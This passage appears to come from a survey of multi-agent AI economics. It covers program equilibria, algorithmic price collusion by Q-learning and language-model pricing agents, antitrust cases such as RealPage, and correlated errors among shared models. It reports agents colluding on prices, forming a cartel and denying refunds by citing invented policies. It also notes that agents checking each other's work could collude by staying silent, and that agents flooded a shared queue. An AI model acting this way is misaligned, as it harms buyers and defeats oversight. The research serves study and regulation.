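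Special hardware can help one party check which program another is running. In remote attestation, a processor computes a short fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip. The other party compares this with the fingerprint of the published code. Cryptographic proofs can show that an output came from a particular program without requiring trust in the chip, but producing them usually takes far more computing than running the program.

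A valid fingerprint does not prove that the program received accurate inputs or oblige the owner to carry out the program's decisions. If a company can cancel a payment that its purchasing program agreed to make, publishing the code gives no more assurance than a promise. Attestation also makes the chip a common cause of failure, since one leaked manufacturer's key could make every fingerprint from those chips untrustworthy. Both sides still depend on a third party, who now runs the shared computer or makes the chip instead of holding the deposits.

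But agents may not need complete certainty to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight kinds of program that received only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. In one set of simulations, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that the opponent was of a kind they would cooperate with. At 47% transparency, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold depends on the eight programs and how the researchers measured similarity between them, but the sharp change suggests that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation.

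### Which program should everyone choose?

Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any possible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player to. Many of these outcomes are unequal. Suppose both players submit the same program, which makes player A always cooperate and player B cooperate half the time, but defects if the other player's program is different. A earns 1.5 on average and B earns 4. A would prefer equal cooperation, but if only A switches programs, B defects and A gets at most 1.

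If A submits an equal version and B submits the unequal one, the programs do not match and both players get 1. Reading code has therefore turned a social dilemma into a coordination problem in which the players prefer different solutions, and they still need a convention or a conversation to settle on one. In *CoopEval* (2026), language models proposed contracts to one another and voted on them, and the paper describes finding a good contract as the critical task. Similarity-based cooperation narrows the choice. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that in certain symmetric games, if the measure of difference meets some natural conditions, only one equilibrium is efficient, and it treats both players equally.

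### Threats, collusion and pressure to be the same

The threat to punish anyone who departs from an agreement can sustain a bad agreement as well as a good one. Readable code also makes bullying easier. In the earlier example of two cars at a narrow gap, a car whose published program always goes forces any car that can read it to wait. If two manufacturers both publish such programs, their cars will crash when they meet at the gap.

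Another danger is collusion, which concerns Duclaux and colleagues in the case of AI agents assigned to check each other's work. If each agent gains by reporting the other but both do better if neither reports, staying silent is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Agents that can read each other's code could make that silence stable, and sellers could use the same method to keep prices high. Developers may therefore want to limit what such agents can learn about each other. People should still be able to inspect the code, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue that regulators can audit a readable program more easily than a neural network.

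The exact-copy program also rewards companies for using the same software as everyone else. Suppose 60% of agents use one version, 40% use another, and they meet at random. Agents with the more common version earn 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 on average, while the others earn 1.8. Companies would have good reason to switch to the more common version, and its advantage would grow as they did. The likely result is a software monoculture, in which one flaw can affect many decision-makers at once. Similarity scores create the same pressure if they reward general resemblance. The proof-based and ε programs largely avoid it because they respond to what another program does, so companies can cooperate without running code that has the same bugs.

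## Pricing programs that cooperate against buyers

Sellers face a prisoner's dilemma too, and their customers benefit from it. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $10 a unit, and each can charge $13 or $15. At $13, 100 people will buy, but at $15 only 90 will. Everyone goes to the cheaper shop, and the shops split the customers equally if their prices match. One shop's profit is then:

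| | Other shop charges $15 | Other shop charges $13 |
|---|---|---|
| This shop charges $15 | $225 | $0 |
| This shop charges $13 | $300 | $150 |

Each shop earns more by charging $13 whatever the other charges, so both charge $13 and earn $150 each. If both charged $15, each would earn $225. Ninety people would pay $2 more, or $180 in total, and ten would go without. If the product is worth $14 on average to those ten, they would lose another $10 by not getting it for $13. Buyers would then lose $190 in total, while the shops would gain $150. The $40 difference is the value lost because ten worthwhile sales no longer happen.

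Shops that compete day after day can escape the dilemma without a contract. A shop that cuts its price from $15 to $13 makes an extra $75 that day. But if the other shop responds by charging $13 for the next two days, the first shop loses $75 on each of those days, so the cut loses money overall. Economists call this response a punishment, and if it keeps prices high without any discussion between the sellers, they call the result tacit collusion.

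Pricing software lets sellers punish a rival's price cut faster. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, point out that a price cut earns little extra profit if rivals detect it and respond quickly. A shop that checked its rival's price once a week would lose a week of sales, while a program might lose only a few minutes' worth. Programs that could read each other's code could verify the threat of punishment in advance, but several experiments suggest that pricing programs can cooperate without doing so.

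### How learning programs raised prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs could learn to collude by trial and error. Two programs repeatedly set prices for products that each cost 1 to make. The products were similar but not identical, so a cheaper seller attracted some of its rival's customers but not all of them. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its own price, was about 1.47. The monopoly price, which would maximise the sellers' combined profit, was about 1.92. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not exchange messages.

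They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' previous prices, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For each price in each situation, it kept an estimate of long-run profit, or 3,375 estimates in all. After every round, it updated the one it had just used:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

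The factor of 0.95 makes later profits count slightly less than immediate ones. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. After a million rounds, about 2% of their choices were still random.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Over 1,000 runs, the average gain was 85%. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

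High prices do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices would raise their profits. So the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round and recorded the response. When both programs had settled on a price of 1.78, for example, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average.

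After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. This pattern fits punishment better than a simple drift back to normal prices. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the profit gain dropped to 16%, and up to about 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse list of available prices. The prospect of later losses therefore probably kept prices high.

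### Would real sellers wait that long?

The obvious objection is that these programs learn very slowly. With one typical setting, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a round. The sellers would charge random prices for much of that time. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports critics' objections that the training is long and costly and that competitors could easily exploit such a program.

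Calvano and colleagues reply that prices rise long before the programs settle, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. To test the effect of training in advance, they paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original training took, so training in advance shortens the delay but does not remove it.

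Programs that explore too little may also end up with high prices by mistake. In the main experiment, each program had found the best reply to the other in about half the runs, and the average program could have gained only 0.2% by changing its strategy. When programs explored less, they seldom found best replies but profits stayed high, so some of those high prices may have come from poor learning instead of collusion. Buyers pay too much either way, but the difference matters to a company, which would probably replace a program that missed easy profits.

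### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the study that Clark and Ershov's article of the same name summarises. It uses detailed public data on German petrol prices. No public record shows which stations used pricing software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in four kinds of behaviour:

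- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how its price responded to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how its price responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when pricing software became widely available in Germany.

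Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that did not could mislead, because a station might adopt it just when its local market is changing for other reasons. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's head office may help pay for the software, and its decision should depend little on conditions around any one station.

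By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%, but not at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would add about €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

If the software had only predicted demand better, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. They did not, which suggests that margins rose elsewhere because competition weakened. In markets where every station had adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station has little reason to cut its price first if its competitors will immediately cut theirs too.

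The study cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbours bought the same product, its design could have kept prices high without any learning between rivals. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

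### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Language models can set prices without special training, which removes the main objection to the earlier experiments. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in almost the same market as Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a program.

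The researchers tested two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 rounds. The first told agents not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second reminded them that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to those of a monopoly. Agents given the first version also answered "Yes" in 20 out of 20 trials when asked whether undercutting would sell more, so the reminder added no new information.

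The agents' notes rarely mentioned price wars, and nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence. The next price was on average 0.039 higher when the sentence was about avoiding a price war and 0.038 lower when it was about undercutting. Both replacements erased the agent's other notes, so the opposite results must have come from the new sentences.

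The agents retaliated only mildly. Even with the first version of the instructions, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other's next price was only about 0.01 lower on average. When the researchers gave the two sellers different versions, the seller whose version included the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. The agents seem to have exaggerated the danger of a price war in their notes. The high prices are therefore less stable than those of the Q-learning programs, at least if sellers can try different instructions.

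It is also hard to predict how a change in the instructions will affect prices. Fish and colleagues told some agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make future punishment less of a deterrent. The average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and price wars came up more often in the agents' notes than before.

The effect also appears in models newer than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, and the profit gain was 43%. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions, but in only 29% with the second,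 where the average price was below the competitive level. Language models that set prices therefore do not always collude, but a seller could cause collusion with an instruction that looks harmless.

### Dividing up the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same language model each decide how much of two goods to sell. The price of each good was 100 minus half its total quantity on sale. In the main version, one seller could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other seller's costs were reversed.

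If the sellers compete in both goods, each price settles at about 63 and each seller earns 1,444 a round. If each sells only the good it makes more cheaply, the prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800. Buyers then lose a third of their surplus, which is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid. In one run with GPT-4.1, the agents divided the goods completely, and buyers' surplus was 27% lower than under competition.

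A seller could make an extra 200 by returning to the other market for one round if its rival kept its output the same. But if competition then resumed in both goods, the seller would lose 356 in every later round. The agents never returned to a market they had left, even though they could not exchange messages.

Part of this division may be ordinary specialisation, since it leaves each good to the cheaper producer. But GPT-4.1 agents divided the markets even when the costs were 49 and 50 and specialising would save almost nothing. Many of the six models Lin and colleagues tested could divide the markets, but only a few also limited output enough to hurt buyers.

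### When the sellers can talk

Sellers who will meet again can use messages to agree on a price to defend, although promises are worthless in a single prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

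Without the private channel, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Competing sellers with equal costs and similar products would also charge the same price, and Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were.

Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a 2026 study by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School in which 20 models ran simulated vending machines for a year. The models had to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and handle complaints. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email one another. Their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct, but some agents colluded on prices, and some refused refunds by citing policies that did not exist.

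Three agents formed a cartel called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices and called it a "declaration of war".

### What the law prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the European Union's treaty both prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition, including agreements carried out by software. But both generally allow a seller to watch its rivals' public prices and respond independently, even if prices end up high. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a company that decides on its own to adopt pricing software would therefore not break competition law in most jurisdictions. These laws would also not prohibit what the Q-learning programs and Fish and colleagues' agents did, since they interacted only through prices.

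Shared software is harder to classify. Lawyers call an arrangement "hub-and-spoke" if competitors coordinate through a common supplier or adviser rather than directly. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that authorities could presume an agency had taken part in the coordination if it knew of the message and did not distance itself from the cap.

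The main American case concerned RealPage, a Texas company whose software gives landlords daily recommendations on rents. The Justice Department and several states alleged that the company used confidential data from competing landlords to align their rents. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV.

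RealPage agreed in November 2025 to settle without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026), though the state is continuing its own case. The court also approved settlements with two large landlords, Greystar (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026) and LivCor (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). Because RealPage settled, the court did not have to decide whether landlords who follow the same software's recommendations have made an illegal agreement.

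National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the settlement's main terms. RealPage's software can no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends rents. The company may train the software on such data only if it is at least 12 months old, and may not model local effects for any area smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices. ProPublica reports that RealPage will also stop running market surveys to collect confidential information.

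Two states went further in October 2025. New York prohibited landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California passed a law that covers every industry and took effect in January 2026. It prohibits using a shared pricing program as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring anyone to adopt the prices such a program recommends. Neither law prohibits separate programs from independently learning to keep prices high.

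Companies may be held responsible for software they do not understand. In a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### Which remedies would help buyers?

A critic of the RealPage settlement and a law firm advising landlords both thought it changed little. The critic, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters': Trump DOJ Settles Price-Fixing Case With RealPage*, said it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". The law firm, Taft, wrote in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that landlords could move forward "mostly with business as usual".

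Limits on data sharing still address a real problem, because the rents in competitors' current leases reveal much more than advertised rents do. But these limits have no effect on programs that need only public prices. German petrol stations can monitor one another because the government publishes their prices, and hiding the prices would also make it harder for drivers to find cheap petrol.

A shared program can also raise prices without any shared data. Suppose the two shops at the start of this section bought their software from one developer, who received a share of their profits. The developer would earn more from a program that always charged $15, which brings the shops a combined $450, than from one that charged $13, which brings them $300. A ban on common software would prevent this, but it would also take useful software away from small sellers that cannot build their own, and it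 would not stop separate programs from learning to collude. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as common software, since products from different suppliers may run on the same language model.

Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities first survey which petrol stations use which software. This is sensible, because a ban would help in Germany only if the stations that raised their margins had been using the same program.

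Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain a company's pricing program and test it in a simulated market. They could force a rival to cut its price and see how the program responds, an experiment they could never run on a human manager. But even competitive sellers often cut their prices in response, so the test would have to look for cuts deeper than the seller's immediate interest could explain.

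A program might also pass the test but collude in practice. The Q-learning programs lost most of their extra profit when they were paired with unfamiliar programs, so a test against a standard opponent could miss collusion between two programs that had competed for months. For language models, testers would need the exact instructions and model version, and would have to repeat the test whenever either changed. They could not rely on the model's own assurances. GPT-4 answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

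Garra compared three other remedies in simulated markets. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but did not eliminate collusion. A financial penalty that increased with the overcharge brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active new competitor worked best. New competition also weakened collusion in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. When a seller entered and left the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and undercutting was often profitable.

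In the two-shop example, each shop makes an extra $75 a day from the higher price and overcharges its 45 customers by a total of $90. American law allows victims of price-fixing to claim triple damages, here $270. Collusion would become unprofitable if the chance of having to pay them were more than 75/270, or about 28%. But a court would need to estimate the competitive price, which Garra knew exactly from the simulation's equations. Under current law, it would also need proof of an agreement. Helping new sellers enter a market requires neither, so it may be the more practical remedy for tacit collusion, though it will do little where entry is slow or expensive, as it is for apartment buildings.

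## Agents built on the same language model

Agents that run on the same language model can make matching choices without communicating. This helps when they have to pick the same file name, for example, but hurts when they have to stay out of each other's way. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for the harmful case, in which agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses.

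### Matching and differing

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They gave 301 people and 16 language models 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, others had to match an unseen partner's answer, and the rest had to give a different answer from their partner's. Each model did every task 50 times under each set of instructions.

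The design separates two kinds of similarity between agents. Primary monoculture is how often agents make the same choice when they have no incentive to. Strategic monoculture is how much they raise or lower that rate when they are rewarded for matching or differing.

| Chance of the same answer | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
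| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models did respond to incentives. The number 1 made up 5.8% of their answers when they could name any positive number, and 78.8% when they had to match. When matching was rewarded, copies of a model matched more than twice as often as people. When differing was rewarded, they still gave the same answer nearly seven times as often as people. Copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the same answer 93% of the time when they were supposed to differ, slightly more often than with no incentive.

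The first column probably overstates primary monoculture. The instructions for matching and differing told the models to think thoroughly, but the neutral instructions did not. Adding this advice to the neutral instructions reduced agreement between copies to 45%. The table therefore understates the effect of the incentive to match and overstates the effect of the incentive to differ.

The models failed to give different answers even though they could list plenty of valid ones. In their written reasoning, they usually planned to choose something obscure, which was the right idea, but two copies that follow the same reasoning may well arrive at the same obscure answer. If both partners instead chose at random from the same n answers, they would match only 1/n of the time.

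### Thirty agents with one idea

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, but Anthropic reported similar behaviour in August 2026. In one test, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them named their branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

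A duplicate name is easy to fix, but other matching choices do more harm. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, even though they could communicate, which lowered everyone's rewards. Identical programs can use their similarity to sustain cooperation, as the exact-copy program does, but only if their shared strategy is cooperative.

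In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

An invented example shows why frequent requests are tempting. Suppose 20 agents share a computer that can do 100 units of work a second. Each job takes 10 units, and answering a request takes 0.1, even if the answer is no. The computer gives out places in proportion to the number of requests each agent makes. One agent then completes this many jobs a second:

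| | Others ask once a second | Others ask 30 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| This agent asks once a second | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| This agent asks 30 times a second | 5.8 | 0.20 |

Asking 30 times a second is better for each agent whatever the others do. But if they all do it, answering requests uses 60% of the computer's capacity, and each agent completes fewer than half as many jobs as when they all ask once a second. A developer who tested one such agent among agents that ask less often would see its output rise almost twelvefold and conclude that the method worked.

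Conformity, which Anthropic presents as the cause of the flooded queue, is only part of the explanation. The example is a social dilemma, so selfish agents built on 20 different models might flood the queue too. Using the same model makes flooding more certain because no agent happens to be more patient or to think of something else.

### Does mixing models help?

Mixing models helps a lot when the choice is arbitrary. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, it cut unwanted matches from 27% to 8%, though it also cut wanted matches from 72% to 52%. Mixing helps less on questions with a right answer, because models from different developers can give the same wrong answer.

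Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They took answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face, and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
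| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and again found strongly correlated errors.

Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often on HELM, and 5 points more on Hugging Face, than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, where the models' sizes were known, being larger made almost no difference after accounting for accuracy and other features, but models of similar size agreed more often than models of very different sizes.

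As with language-model traders, more agreement does not necessarily mean more shared failures, because better models also make fewer mistakes. Those that remain naturally fall on the most tempting wrong answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two models that each err 30% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 both err on 15.3% of false claims. Two better models that err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.6 both err on only 6.4%.

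The formula also explains why mixing models can bring little or no benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families by reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family, 0.26 against 0.36. But both models in a mixed pair accepted a false claim almost as often as both models in a same-family pair, 8.9% of the time against 9.8%. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Differences in accuracy between models outweighed the gain from lower correlation.

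Other recent studies also find that using models from different developers does little to guarantee different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that grade other models' answers, found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, similar to the 0.40 between pairs of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and weaker open-weight ones was only 0.07. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among people. However, the human range comes from earlier research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

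Correlated errors make a vote among models much less useful. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the reasoning behind the earlier variance formula, they were worth

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. But the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings.

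A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17. No method of choosing among their answers could have solved those problems, though a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Chen still found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model when the models were of similar quality. A second model is therefore worth adding if it is about as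 accurate as the first and is known to fail on different questions. A different provider is weaker evidence of that than testing.

### Programmers who made the same mistakes

Software engineers faced the problem of correlated failures long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

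Every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. In an early analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher did not explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistake.

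Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs, and did not conclude that the method never works. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of the method's supporters of making inaccurate statements when they criticised the experiment. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cheap code from language models has revived interest in writing many versions of a program. Versions from one language model would probably be less independent than the students' programs, because they would have the same author as well as the same problem to solve.

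### When a better algorithm makes decisions worse

A shared algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can rank the applicants with its own interviewers or with an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking.

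Suppose there are three applicants, one of them outstanding. A ranking either puts this person first or misses their talent completely and puts them last. Each firm's interviewers put them first 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's, while the algorithm does so 70% of the time. The chance that one particular firm hires the outstanding applicant is then:

| | Other firm uses interviewers | Other firm uses the algorithm |
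|---|---|---|
| This firm uses interviewers | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But when both use it, their combined chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is 70%, compared with 75% when both use interviewers. Two firms with the same list make the same mistake, while one firm's interviewers may spot an applicant the other's miss. This social dilemma arises here only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 67% and 75%. Above that range, both firms would gain from using the algorithm, and below it, at least one firm would keep its interviewers.

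Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, some algorithm will have this effect however accurate the interviewers are. The first condition is that a firm that hires second does better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. The second is that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either is on average better than the second choice in the same ranking.

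These conditions hold in several standard ranking models, but not all. In the Plackett–Luce model, sharing an algorithm does no harm. The losses can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's numerical examples the loss is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. But a small, steady loss may go unnoticed for years because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

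A shared algorithm can still draw on more than one judgment. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm that combines many others can do at least as well as using them separately. In the example, both firms could share a list that ranks one interview team's favourite first and the other team's favourite among the remaining applicants second. They would then hire the outstanding applicant 75% of the time, just as they would with separate lists.

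Kim and colleagues used real résumés in simulated job markets to test the effect of firms sharing a language model. Firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random. The latest models' greater accuracy apparently outweighed the similarity of their errors, although people had rated only 30 of the résumés.

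### Making identical agents differ

Identical agents can avoid one another only if something distinguishes them, and an identity number is often enough. If each agent adds its number to its branch names, the names cannot clash, just as unique transponder addresses break ties between aircraft. Agents can also use their numbers to divide up work, with agent 7 taking task 7. Simply warning the agents is much less effective. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an exact copy, unwanted matches fell by only 2 percentage points.

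Assigned roles can have the same effect as numbers if no two agents have the same role. Anthropic tried prescribing roles and appointing one agent as chief executive when groups of agents built games, but neither made much difference. That experiment tested whether agents could build a good game together, which takes much more than avoiding duplicate work.

Random choice also works, but language models are poor at it. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random. Copies of a model still picked the same answer 12% of the time, while truly random picks from the same 100 answers would match 1% of the time. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their output more random, reduced both unwanted and wanted matches. Giving agents an ordinary random-number generator is better because they can use it only when they need to differ.

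The same generator could set random delays. None of these experiments tested such delays, but a simple calculation suggests they could help. Suppose 30 agents would otherwise send a request at the same moment. If each picks one of 1,000 time slots at random, the chance that a given agent has its slot to itself is 0.999²⁹, or about 97%. With only 30 slots, the chance is about 37%.

Delays spread requests out but do not reduce their number. To reduce it, agents could double their waiting time after each refusal. An agent that started with a wait of one thirtieth of a second would make 17 requests in the first hour instead of 108,000. But an agent that ignored this rule would get ahead of the others, so the queue has to remove the incentive to ignore it. The queue could record each agent's first request, hold that agent's place in line and ignore any repeats.

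Varied context is less dependable. Ballestero and colleagues had copies of each model imitate 50 real people, based on their age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. The copies behaved more like people, but still gave matching answers too often when they were supposed to differ. The personas did not reduce unwanted matches at all when the partners were different models. A short biography influences an agent much less than months of work for different clients, and Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than those in its tests.

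Anthropic also suggests a central forum where agents could agree on common rules. This would suit the job queue, where the agents had no other way to coordinate, but agents that can communicate may still make similar choices. When Anthropic asked a group of agents that could communicate to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures.

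## Teams of language-model agents sharing work and resources

Agents that work side by side also affect one another. One can spend a budget that another needed, or show it a way to cheat. Almost all the evidence on how language models handle this comes from simulations, though many give the agents realistic tools, such as calendars and shared code.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

When each person has their own agent, the agents have to coordinate over things their users share. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether groups do better this way or with a single agent, the coordinator, serving everyone. Its 77 simulated scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, programmers trying to merge fixes before a release, patients who need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and people placing a joint order or booking.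 The agents could exchange messages in only some of the teams.

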